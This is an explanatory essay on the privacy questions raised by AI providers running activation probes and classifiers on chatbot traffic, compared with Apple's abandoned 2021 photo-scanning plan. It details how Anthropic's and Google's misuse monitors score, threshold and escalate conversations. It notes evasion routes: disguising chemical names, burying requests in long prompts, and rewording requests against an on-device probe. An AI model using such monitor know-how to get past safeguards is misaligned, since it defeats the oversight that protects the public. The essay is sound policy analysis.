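# Privacy and surveillance questions raised by scanning model activations on user traffic

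## Background: scanning on a phone and scanning inside a model

Activation scanning means running small detectors on the numbers a large language model computes while it answers users. AI companies use it to catch misuse, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The detectors check conversations without any prior suspicion of the user. This resembles client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone or computer checks their files or messages and reports matches to someone else. Cryptographers and civil liberties groups strongly opposed client-side scanning when Apple proposed a version of it in 2021, and their objections are a natural starting point for asking what could go wrong with activation scanning.

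### From the keyboard to the probe

Questions typed into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini go to a data centre, because models of that size do not fit on a phone. Encryption protects each question on the way, but the provider's server decrypts it because the model needs the actual text to reply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can therefore read conversations with their chatbots if necessary, including those they do not use for training, as heise online's *Confer* points out. The chatbot Confer, from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, is an exception. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, it encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green expected people to send far more private data off their devices as AI systems spread, including their most intimate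 conversations.

The model splits the question into short pieces, each a word or part of a word, and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of processing stages called layers, and a large model has dozens of these. Each layer recalculates the numbers for a piece based on the pieces before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after a sentence about mortgages than after one about rivers. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a piece of text. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, but together they contain a lot of information about the text's subject.

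A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a score for one detection target, meaning the kind of content or conduct the scanner is meant to find. Suppose a provider runs a probe for attempts to make poison gas, which its engineers have trained on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. A parent asks the provider's chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to keep under the same sink. The question brings up bleach, ammonia and toxic fumes, and so would a question from someone who wanted to gas a neighbour. While the model works out its answer, the probe computes a score from the activations, with no reason attached. If the score is above a threshold the provider has chosen, the system flags the exchange, meaning the prompt and the model's reply. A good probe gives the parent's question a low score, because the activations for the two requests differ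 even where the words overlap. A poor probe gives it a score high enough to be flagged.

A text classifier does the same job by running a separate model on the conversation's text. The probe takes less extra computation because it uses activations the chatbot already computes while producing its reply. Both normally run on the provider's servers, where the conversation is readable at least until the chatbot has answered.

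### Encrypted messages and the attempt to scan around encryption

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people communicating can read the messages, and the company running the service cannot. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that the sender's device scrambles each message, the company passes the scrambled version along, and only the recipient's device holds the secret key that unscrambles it. Green writes in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* that WhatsApp's keys exist only on users' devices, so even a hacker inside Meta's servers should find nothing legible.

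Knodel and colleagues stress that the guarantee requires outsiders to be unable to learn anything about a message's content, even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. By that standard, a scanner that sends a third party a single yes or no about a message violates the guarantee.

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from scanning content on its servers. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) defines it as the monitoring of content on a user's device by someone or something other than the user. In *Mental Models, Expectations and Implications of Client-Side Scanning*, Bhardwaj, Guthoff and colleagues (2024) interviewed 28 experts and found that they understood the term to mean very different systems. Antivirus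 programs and ad blockers also scan a device, and few people mind them.

### Apple's plan of 2021

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. Large technology companies had scanned their cloud storage for such images for years but, as the US advocacy group Public Knowledge observed just after the announcement, no major company had put the scanning step on the customer's phone. Apple had less need to do so than a messaging company, because iCloud Photos was not end-to-end encrypted at the time. It presented the design as more private than a cloud scan because Apple would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

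Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a system for checking photos bound for iCloud against known abuse images. An algorithm named NeuralHash would turn each photo into a fingerprint, a number that stays the same if someone crops the picture, resizes it or makes it black and white. The phone would compare this with an unreadable list of fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child safety organisations. Cryptography would hide the result from the phone's owner. Each photo would carry a sealed "safety voucher" containing the result and a reduced copy of the image, and Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold number of matches. To enforce this, the system would split a secret into shares. If the threshold is ten, at least ten shares are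 needed to learn anything about the secret, and any ten are enough to rebuild it. Apple's reviewers would then look at the image copies, and if they confirmed the match, Apple would close the account and send a report to NCMEC.

The threshold was to start at 30 images. Apple (2021) reported in its *Security Threat Model Review* that it had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be safe, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photos. Even a library of a million photos would then produce only one false match on average, far below the threshold, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. It would also use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments, so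 that no single government could add an image of its choosing.

These figures are a poor guide to activation scanning because NeuralHash, as Apple emphasised, could only recognise copies of pictures already on the list. A probe has no list and scores new conversations by how closely they resemble a kind of content, so its errors depend on how well that resemblance tracks real harm.

The announcement drew immediate protest. On 19 August a coalition of more than 90 civil society groups, according to the Global Encryption Coalition's *Open Letter* (2021), wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. In the letter, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) signed and published, the groups predicted that governments would press Apple to look for pictures of protests or human rights abuses, and to search every image on the device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2021) and two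 other campaign groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures. Some of the anger was about a separate feature in the same announcement, which would warn children about nude images in their messages and could notify the parents of the youngest.

Apple responded to the central charge in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), promising to refuse any government's request to expand the system. On 3 September, Fortune (2021) reported, Apple postponed the features to collect more input, and in December 2022 it dropped the photo scan. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in terms close to those of the company's critics (Apple, 2023). He wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and asked how users could be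 sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political or religious activity. He also wrote that scanning on other platforms had caught parents who had shared perfectly normal pictures of their babies.

### The objections in "Bugs in our Pockets"

*Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the technical case against client-side scanning. The paper has fourteen authors, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, and first appeared in 2021 before being revised for the journal version. One of its objections is that a scanner on a phone could examine notes the owner never meant to send to anyone, whereas a scan in the cloud covers only what people have uploaded or shared. Unlike antivirus software, client-side scanning works against the device's owner. It also gives attackers a copy of the scanner to study. Outsiders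 took barely two weeks to reverse engineer a version of NeuralHash already on iPhones, and within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous experimenters had built images whose fingerprints matched those of unrelated pictures.

Four further concerns depend less obviously on where the scanner runs: function creep, state pressure, false accusation and lack of transparency. These are the concerns to check for in activation scanning.

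Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond those that justified it, without a new justification. Abelson and colleagues expect it because the technical barrier is low. Adding a target requires only new entries on the list, and a software update can extend the scan from photos to text or video. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In their example, a court orders the blocking of intimate images posted without consent, and then copyright owners sue for the same treatment.

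Governments can also force the change. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but Abelson and colleagues doubt that it could have done so, given that it had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Those concessions concerned storage and an app, so they are better evidence of Apple's weak bargaining position than of what happens to scanners. China's Green Dam software is a closer precedent. The authorities required it on every new PC from 2009 and advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them.

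Scanning can lead to false accusations by accident or through a deliberate attack. Messaging services carry billions of messages a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand would send millions of harmless ones to human reviewers. An attacker could also send someone harmless pictures built to set off the scanner, or use malware to plant real abuse images on their phone. Apple's reviewers would have recognised the harmless pictures, but the planted images would have looked like any other genuine match.

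The last concern is that outsiders cannot see what a scanner looks for. Publishing abuse images is a crime, so the list has to stay secret, and a secret list can grow without public notice. As a partial remedy, Apple offered to publish a checksum of the list. Users could then confirm that their phones held the same list as everyone else's, and auditors could confirm how Apple had assembled it. Abelson and colleagues reply that auditors would still have to trust the child safety organisations' description of the entries.

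"Bugs in Our Pockets" finds no design for client-side scanning that would help the police substantially without seriously endangering everyone else. One reason it gives is that democracies restrain surveillance partly by keeping it expensive. The average wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 in 2020, but once a scanner covers everybody, each additional search is nearly free.

### The case for scanning

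Supporters of scanning emphasize the harm to the children in the images. Sarah Gardner, the chief executive of the Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple in 2023 that detecting the images respects the privacy of survivors, who suffer again each time someone shares the images. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) makes this argument at length. Ian Levy was then technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They stated that the paper was not government policy.

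In their view the public debate had fixed on offenders who exchange known images and had neglected other harms, such as strangers who groom children online or pay to watch live abuse. They also thought that the usual headline number, the 29.4 million reports that NCMEC received in 2021, said little without context, partly because many reports concern images that people pass around in disgust or as a misplaced joke. They preferred to follow the British cases:

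| United Kingdom, 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Industry reports that reached the National Crime Agency | 102,842 |
| Reports that the agency passed to local forces and its own teams | 20,038 |
| Arrests and voluntary police interviews | over 6,500 |
| Children whom the authorities safeguarded or protected | over 8,700 |

These results came from services whose operators could still read users' content through server-side scanning, human moderation and user reports. They show what encryption puts at risk but do not measure what client-side scanning would recover. Levy and Robinson also concede that the data cannot be used to link individual reports to convictions.

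Levy and Robinson consider the objections solvable. They say a false match would have to pass several independent checks before it reached the police. To prevent the list from being widened, they propose that child protection bodies keep one consistent database, with cryptographic assurances that the public can see and auditors can test in private. Offenders may well disable a scanner on their own phones, but a child who is being groomed has no reason to. To protect that child, they suggest a language model that runs entirely on the child's device, warns of a risky conversation and encourages the child to report it, so that nothing reaches the company without the child's involvement. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, a conclusion that Abelson and colleagues flatly reject.

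Levy and Robinson oppose some proposals in which an AI system would infer guilt from an account's behaviour, without access to content, and pass the name to the police. They parody the resulting tip as "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", with no explanation or supporting evidence. They argue that such a tip would almost certainly fall short of what the law requires for surveillance or an arrest, and that investigators need to see the illegal material itself.

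## How providers scan activations on live traffic

In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a technical paper about probes for its own chatbot. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system meant to stop Anthropic's Claude from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Both teams explain in detail how they built their probes but write far less about what happens to a user whose exchange a probe flags.

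### Training a probe

Developers train a probe on examples labeled harmful or harmless. Real conversations about making nerve agents are scarce, so developers usually ask a language model to write some. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for such probes is almost always synthetic, and tens to hundreds of examples can be enough. Anthropic had a language model write examples based on a list of what Claude may and may not help with. A large text classifier then scored each exchange, and the probe learned to reproduce those scores. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their exchanges, because more did not improve the probe. However, they suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers, which gives a provider a reason to train on its users' conversations.

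Google used conversations from its users to train its probe. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled, 41 longer attack conversations, and 1,206 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts included random samples of chat and coding traffic from a Google product that offers Gemini, with personal details removed. Traffic from a second Google product, cleaned in the same way, was used for tuning and testing. The users whose traffic was sampled were not under suspicion, since their prompts served as examples of harmless traffic. Kramár and colleagues do not explain how Google removed the personal details or what it had told the users.

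The engineers next run every example through the chatbot and collect the activations. Google takes them from a single layer halfway through the model and saves them to disk. Anthropic joins the activations from all layers into one list, which is too large to store conveniently, so its engineers recompute the activations during training.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, turns an activation into a score with one formula:

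score = σ(w·x + b)

The score is σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation and w is a list with one weight for each number in x. To compute w·x, multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. After that, w and b stay fixed and are the same for every user.

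Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose training produced the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant b = −1. A parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to store together might produce the activation (0.4, 0.9, 0.2), and someone who wants to gas a neighbour might produce (1.5, 0.2, 0.4).

| | w·x + b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |
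| Would-be poisoner | 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system would flag only the second request. Harmful requests are far rarer among real users than among training examples, so a high score in live traffic is weaker evidence than it looks, and the score of 0.88 does not mean that the user is 88% likely to be a poisoner.

### Smoothing the scores and setting a threshold

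A probe can produce a new score with every token (a short piece of text that the model processes) of the prompt and the reply. One odd token could push the score over the threshold in an otherwise innocent conversation. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores, the values of w·x + b before the sigmoid, over 16 tokens during training. If four neighbouring tokens have raw scores of −1, −1, 3 and −1, their average is 0, which gives a score of 0.5, while the third token alone would give 0.95. Four tokens with raw scores of 2, 2, 3 and 2 average 2.25, which still gives a score of 0.90.

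In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window. It blends each new raw score into the previous average, so the server needs to keep only one number from token to token. Smoothing therefore requires no stored record of the conversation.

Training on whole conversations creates another difficulty. The label covers the entire exchange, yet a conversation that ends with a request for a weapon may start with ordinary chemistry homework. If one conversation turns harmful and another with the same opening does not, standard training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight in the training error:

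weight of token t = exp(z_t/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens)

In this formula, z_t is the smoothed raw score at token t, and τ (set to 1) controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With smoothed scores of −2, −2 and 2, the last token gets about 96% of the weight. In a conversation labelled harmful, the probe can therefore give a harmless opening low scores with almost no increase in training loss. In a conversation labelled harmless, most of the weight falls on the worst false alarm. This weighting suits live use, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

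The provider must also decide how high a score should trigger action. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted total of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question. They accept occasional false alarms on cybersecurity questions because such questions closely resemble attacks. Students and professionals in the field a probe covers are therefore the most exposed to false flags.

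### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that combines a linear probe with a text classifier. The probe scores every exchange, and when the score passes a first threshold, the system escalates the exchange to the classifier, which takes more compute to run. The classifier is a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic has trained to recognise weapons-related misuse. It evaluates the prompt and the reply together because attackers had learned to disguise each half. For example, some had Claude call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the reply looked innocent without the prompt.

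The final decision combines the raw scores of both detectors:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives a chemistry student's question a raw score of 2, high enough to escalate it to the text classifier, which gives it −3. The combined score still gives the probe slightly more weight (0.55) than the classifier (0.45), so it is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, or 0.44 after the sigmoid. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would let the exchange through. If the classifier had given the question 3 instead, the combined score would be 2.45, or 0.92 after the sigmoid, and the system would flag the exchange.

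Cunningham and colleagues had good reason to combine the probe with the Haiku classifier. On a set of about 7,000 attack exchanges, the probe was nearly as good as the classifier at catching harmful replies, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the classifier also tended to disagree more than two text classifiers did, which is useful because averaging helps most when detectors make different mistakes.

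Anthropic tried the full system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second model, a text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic deliberately set the first threshold low because escalation alone does not interrupt the user. As a result, the classifier read the text of roughly a hundred cleared exchanges for every one that the system flagged.

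The 0.05% is hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues call the trial a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores traffic without affecting users, but they define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the same number as a refusal rate on harmless queries. Neither account mentions anyone checking the flagged exchanges for harm, so the figure is best read as how often the system flagged traffic and cannot show how often it was wrong.

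The rate also should not be applied to later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same arrangement for cyberattacks, with a probe screening all traffic ahead of a text classifier. In this case, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and acknowledged that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work.

### Google's probes for Gemini

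Kramár and colleagues also place a language model behind the probe, but they use two thresholds:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Harmless |
| Between the thresholds | A language model reads the prompt and decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | Harmful |

In Anthropic's system, a high probe score always leads to a second check. In Google's cascade, the system treats a prompt with a very high score as an attack without a text classifier reading it first. This saves computing and exposes fewer prompts to a second model, but nothing corrects the probe's mistakes when its scores are very high. Kramár and colleagues' best combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, as the second stage. They report that it had to read 8% of prompts in their main results and about 3% in an appendix, and they don't explain the difference.

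Much of the work went into very long inputs. Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, enough for several large codebases, and an attacker can hide one harmful request in the middle. A probe that averages over the whole prompt will miss it. If 990 tokens have a raw score of −2 and ten consecutive tokens score 4, the average is −1.94, almost the same as for a harmless text.

For their further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected a design with the cumbersome name Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. It works in three steps. A small neural network first transforms the activation of each token. The probe then slides a window of ten tokens along the text and computes a weighted average in each position:

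window average = (sum of α_j × v_j) / (sum of α_j)

Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a weight that the probe computes from the token's activation, so that informative words count more than filler. The probe does this with ten separately trained sets of weights. Finally, it takes the highest window average as its result, which would be 4 in the example above.

In tests with prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, a plain averaging probe missed 99% of the buried attacks, while the selected design missed 3%. The selected design was trained only on short prompts. Training an older design directly on long texts was possible but raised the cost of training 22-fold. The result of scanning a long document depends on its most suspicious passage. If a user pastes in an entire codebase or a year of correspondence, the probe checks every stretch of ten tokens, and one stretch can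 be enough for a flag.

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes against cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Google, like Anthropic, therefore scans activations, though the scale is unknown. The researchers do not identify the products, confirm that the live probe has the design they selected, or report how often it fires. Their experiments covered only prompts, whereas Anthropic's probe also scans the reply.

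### Why scanning everything costs so little

A probe needs far less computing than a text classifier because it reuses activations that the chatbot would otherwise discard. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that has 46 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per layer for each token. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A small external model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. By the same rule, a chatbot with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent.

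Other researchers have found similar or larger gaps. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation.

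A complete system costs more than its probe, because the second stage still has to read the escalated exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of Anthropic's safeguards:

| System | Detectors | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One text classifier for prompts, one for replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One text classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
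| Two-stage cascade | A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe, then the probe and a text classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut the cascade's compute use to about one-eighth. The refusal rate was slightly higher than in the two earlier systems. Anthropic estimates that the full system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version of these safeguards. The text classifier uses nearly all of that added compute, so the total depends mainly on how much traffic the probe escalates.

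Each additional detection target needs another probe, and *GateWatch* (2026) points to the resources needed to run many probes side by side without slowing the chatbot down. The arithmetic would hardly limit a provider. A hundred probes of the size in Anthropic's example would need about 38 million operations per token, still less than half a percent of what the small external model needs. Memory, labelled examples and second-stage checks are more likely constraints. A provider that has already built the system can thus screen every conversation for a new subject with very little extra computation. "Bugs in Our Pockets" warns of a situation close to this when it contrasts scanners with expensive wiretaps.

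### What can follow a flag

A flag first affects the reply. In Anthropic's January design, the system scores the answer while Claude is writing it, and a flag blocks the rest. Kramár and colleagues write only that a high score can trigger a "misuse mitigation" in place of a normal answer, without specifying what Gemini does.

Anthropic responds more mildly to flagged requests in later models. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps goes to a Claude Opus model instead, and the app tells the user which model handled it. Software developers who connect to Fable directly receive a refusal by default, with a category for the reason. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic originally planned one exception, which was to weaken, without telling users, Fable's answers about building advanced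 AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The revised card lists that subject among the targets of the classifiers that trigger the visible switch. Anthropic doesn't specify in either passage whether a probe or a text classifier detects it.

A probe can score an exchange without leaving a record, so providers decide separately whether to store anything. Neither January paper covers whether the company keeps flagged exchanges or their scores. Anthropic's general rules partly answer this. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage of all prompts and outputs of its most capable models since 9 June 2026, for safety purposes. The rule applies on every platform, whether or not an exchange was flagged. Consumer accounts saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule mainly affected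 businesses with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. In the June terms, Anthropic promised to delete the material automatically after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required the company to keep it.

Stored text makes human review possible. Anthropic gives approved security professionals fewer blocks on their work under a scheme whose rules, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*, require data retention and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. The rules do not specify which detector raises those flags. The January papers do not mention human reviewers of live traffic, so it is unclear whether an employee ever sees an exchange that a probe has escalated.

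Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now choose to keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything. A colleague may now read an employee's flagged conversations. Here too, the description refers only to "automated systems", which may or may not include probes.

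Providers can also reuse flagged traffic for testing. Anthropic sampled real traffic from its "monitoring linear probes" and had a language model grade it to check how often Fable 5.1 blocked legitimate security work. Anthropic says it combined the results in a way that preserves privacy. Here the source explicitly links activation scanning to a later use of what users wrote.

Bans are harder to trace to a probe. Cunningham and colleagues judge single exchanges and do not discuss what repeated flags mean for an account. Kramár and colleagues mention measures against individual users only as something their probes could supplement. In a general account of its safeguards, Anthropic writes that it enforces its rules with automated systems and human review. It also says it built an option to disable Claude's computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. The classifiers it describes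 there are Claude models that read text.

The last possible step is referral, a company's voluntary report of a user to the police or another authority. Neither January paper mentions referral or sets a limit that would prevent a probe's score from leading to one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company disrupted malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026 and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Its introduction does not say which detector, if any, found these operations, so they are not evidence that a probe's score has led to a police report.

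## The argument from client-side scanning, and where the scan takes place

Apple's photo scan would have checked every customer who used iCloud Photos, and a probe checks everyone who uses the chatbot it protects. Someone who opposed Apple's plan might therefore reason as follows:

1. Client-side scanning is objectionable because it (a) searches everyone without suspicion, (b) reaches material that users had not disclosed to the provider, (c) can acquire new targets without users noticing, and (d) harms innocent people through its errors.
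2. Activation scanning has the same four features.
3. Activation scanning is therefore open to the same objections.

Both premises are contested. Levy and Robinson would reject much of the first, since they think careful design can deal with (c) and (d). The second may be true of some features and false of others. Whether (c) and (d) carry over depends on how providers govern their probes and how often the probes err. Whether (a) and (b) carry over depends on where the scan runs and what the user has already handed over.

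The four features may also depend on one another. Technology companies had scanned cloud photo libraries for years, without suspecting particular users and against a secret list, but widespread protest began only when Apple proposed scanning on the phone. This suggests that (b) accounts for much of the objection. Another explanation is that people tolerated cloud scans because they looked only for copies of known images. In that case, a probe, which has no list, could be objectionable even without (b).

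### Searching everyone

Feature (a) is the easiest to establish. Anthropic's probe scores every exchange with the models it protects, and a provider could hardly limit scanning to people it already suspects, because the suspicion usually comes from the scan.

A defender might answer that scoring an exchange is not searching it, since most exchanges get a low score and the user receives the answer as usual. Apple made much the same defence for photos that did not match, and its critics were not satisfied. Whether computing a score amounts to reading the conversation is a separate dispute. Apple's design was also more restrained than Anthropic's in one respect, because Apple could not open any voucher until there were about 30 matches. In Anthropic's trial, a single high score sent an exchange to the second model, which happened to about one exchange in 18.

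Activation scanning therefore has feature (a), but it is less clear how much (a) matters on its own. In *Important Note*, the security engineer Alec Muffett discusses WhatsApp's check for phishing links, which runs on the phone and warns the user about suspicious addresses. A child-safety advocate had cited the check as proof that WhatsApp already scans messages. Muffett thinks the advocate confused two different things, because the warning goes only to the user. Like activation scanning, the check needs no suspicion, so a critic who accepts it must object to something more than (a).

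### What the provider already has

People could dispute whether feature (b) applied even in Apple's case, since the announced plan covered only photos that customers were about to upload to a library Apple could read. Critics worried that the scan would next extend to everything else on the phone. Feature (b) clearly applies to end-to-end encrypted messages.

An ordinary chatbot is different, because the provider would receive exactly the same text without the probe. The probe also does not break a promise of secrecy, since the large providers do not claim to be unable to read chats. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, Green describes the guarantee of end-to-end encryption as keeping readable messages from everyone except the participants' devices and anyone the participants or their devices choose to share them with. Someone who types a question into Claude has chosen to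 share it with Anthropic. If (b) is about access, then (b) does not apply to activation scanning on an ordinary chatbot.

One counterargument is that people confide in chatbots, and someone who tells one about a failing marriage may not be thinking of its operator. Green warns that what a system technically guarantees can differ from what a company leads its users to expect. Green expects American companies to put consent in terms of service that nobody reads, and European companies to ask for it with another pop-up like the cookie banner.

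Knodel and colleagues set a higher standard for AI assistants in encrypted services. The assistant should generally stay off until the user turns it on. The provider should also consider how specific users' choices can be, how clear the choice is, whether everyone in a group has agreed, and whether consent remains valid over time. Terms of service do badly by this standard because accepting them in 2024 is poor evidence that a user agrees to a probe the provider trained in 2026 for a new subject.

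However, a misuse scan would not work on an opt-in basis, because a person who wanted to make poison gas would leave the probe switched off, and the scan would catch almost nobody. Providers have to rely on something weaker than individual consent, such as clear notice and the freedom to use another service. But the alternatives that keep conversations private may be less capable.

A second version of the rejoinder is about how the content is used. A customer who describes symptoms to a pharmacist to get advice might reasonably object if the pharmacist also used the description to assess whether the customer was dealing drugs. Knodel and colleagues propose a similar rule for encrypted services, under which user content sent to a model outside the user's device should be used only to fulfil that user's requests. Chatbot providers have made no such commitment, but the reasoning behind the rule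 does not depend on encryption.

This is a serious objection, but it is different from (b). It applies equally to text classifiers and human moderators, and it does not depend on the case against client-side scanning.

### Muffett's test

Muffett distinguishes client-side scanning from harmless software on a phone by whether the software leaks "even one bit of data to third or fourth parties". The first two parties are the people talking, the third is the platform that carries their messages, and the fourth is an outsider such as the police. Muffett considers Meta's nudity detection for teenagers in Messenger harmless because its purpose is to make the teenager think again.

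For an ordinary chatbot, the result of the test depends on who the second party is. If the user is talking to the provider, the probe's score stays between the two, and a leak occurs only if the provider passes the score on, for instance in a referral to the police. If the user is operating a tool, the provider is a third party, and the whole conversation has leaked to it before the probe runs. In both cases, the probe itself doesn't change the result.

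Muffett also sorts software features by whom they serve:

| Label | Whom the feature serves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The user | A spell-checker |
| Amber | The platform, though users can go elsewhere | Fraud prevention based on metadata |
| Red | The state, or an aim such as preventing terrorism, often with no way for users to avoid it | Logging a fingerprint of every message with a central authority |

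Anything that breaks the secrecy of messages is also red, and an amber feature can turn red when the law makes it compulsory. A probe for nerve agents is hard to classify because the company chooses to run it and users can leave, which suggests amber, but preventing terrorism is one of the aims Muffett lists under red. Muffett devised the scheme for encrypted messengers, where a red feature typically removes secrecy that users had, so the label means less for a chatbot whose provider could always read the conversation.

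### When the provider has given up access

The comparison is much closer when the provider has arranged not to see the conversation. The clearest case is a language model that runs entirely on a phone, where small models are already useful. Google, for example, announced that its Gemini Nano model would monitor phone calls on the device. Muffett does not object to this, provided that no logs, records or cues leave the phone.

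Suppose a manufacturer builds a probe into a model of this kind. If a high score only makes the model decline to answer, nothing leaves the phone and the probe passes Muffett's test, although the software now works against its owner. If the phone reports the high score to the manufacturer, the probe is fully a client-side scanner, because it checks text on the user's device that the user has sent to nobody and informs someone else. The probe would fail the test even if the phone sent only a weekly count of high scores, without any text.

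Here the analogy is exact, so the objections that depend on the device apply again. Attackers would have a copy of the probe and could reword a request until its score fell below the threshold, without the manufacturer seeing any of the attempts. The device could also report a conversation that previously only its owner would have seen.

Confidential computing raises the same problem in a data centre. It processes data in sealed hardware that the operator cannot look into and whose software outsiders can verify. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the phone. As Green describes it, the machines load only approved software and keep no long-term record, and Apple sends each request to a different random server. Each machine also reports a fingerprint of its software, which must match one in a public log so that Apple cannot change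 the software unnoticed. Green considers this much weaker than encryption, because it relies on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right, but much better than ordinary servers that employees can presumably log into.

A probe could run inside the sealed machine. The operator learns nothing if the probe's score only leads the model to refuse, but if the machine sends the operator a flag, the operator learns something about a conversation it had promised to be unable to read. Feature (b) is then fully present, even though the scan runs on a server. Whether the scan runs on a device or a server therefore matters less than whether the provider could have read the material without the scanner.

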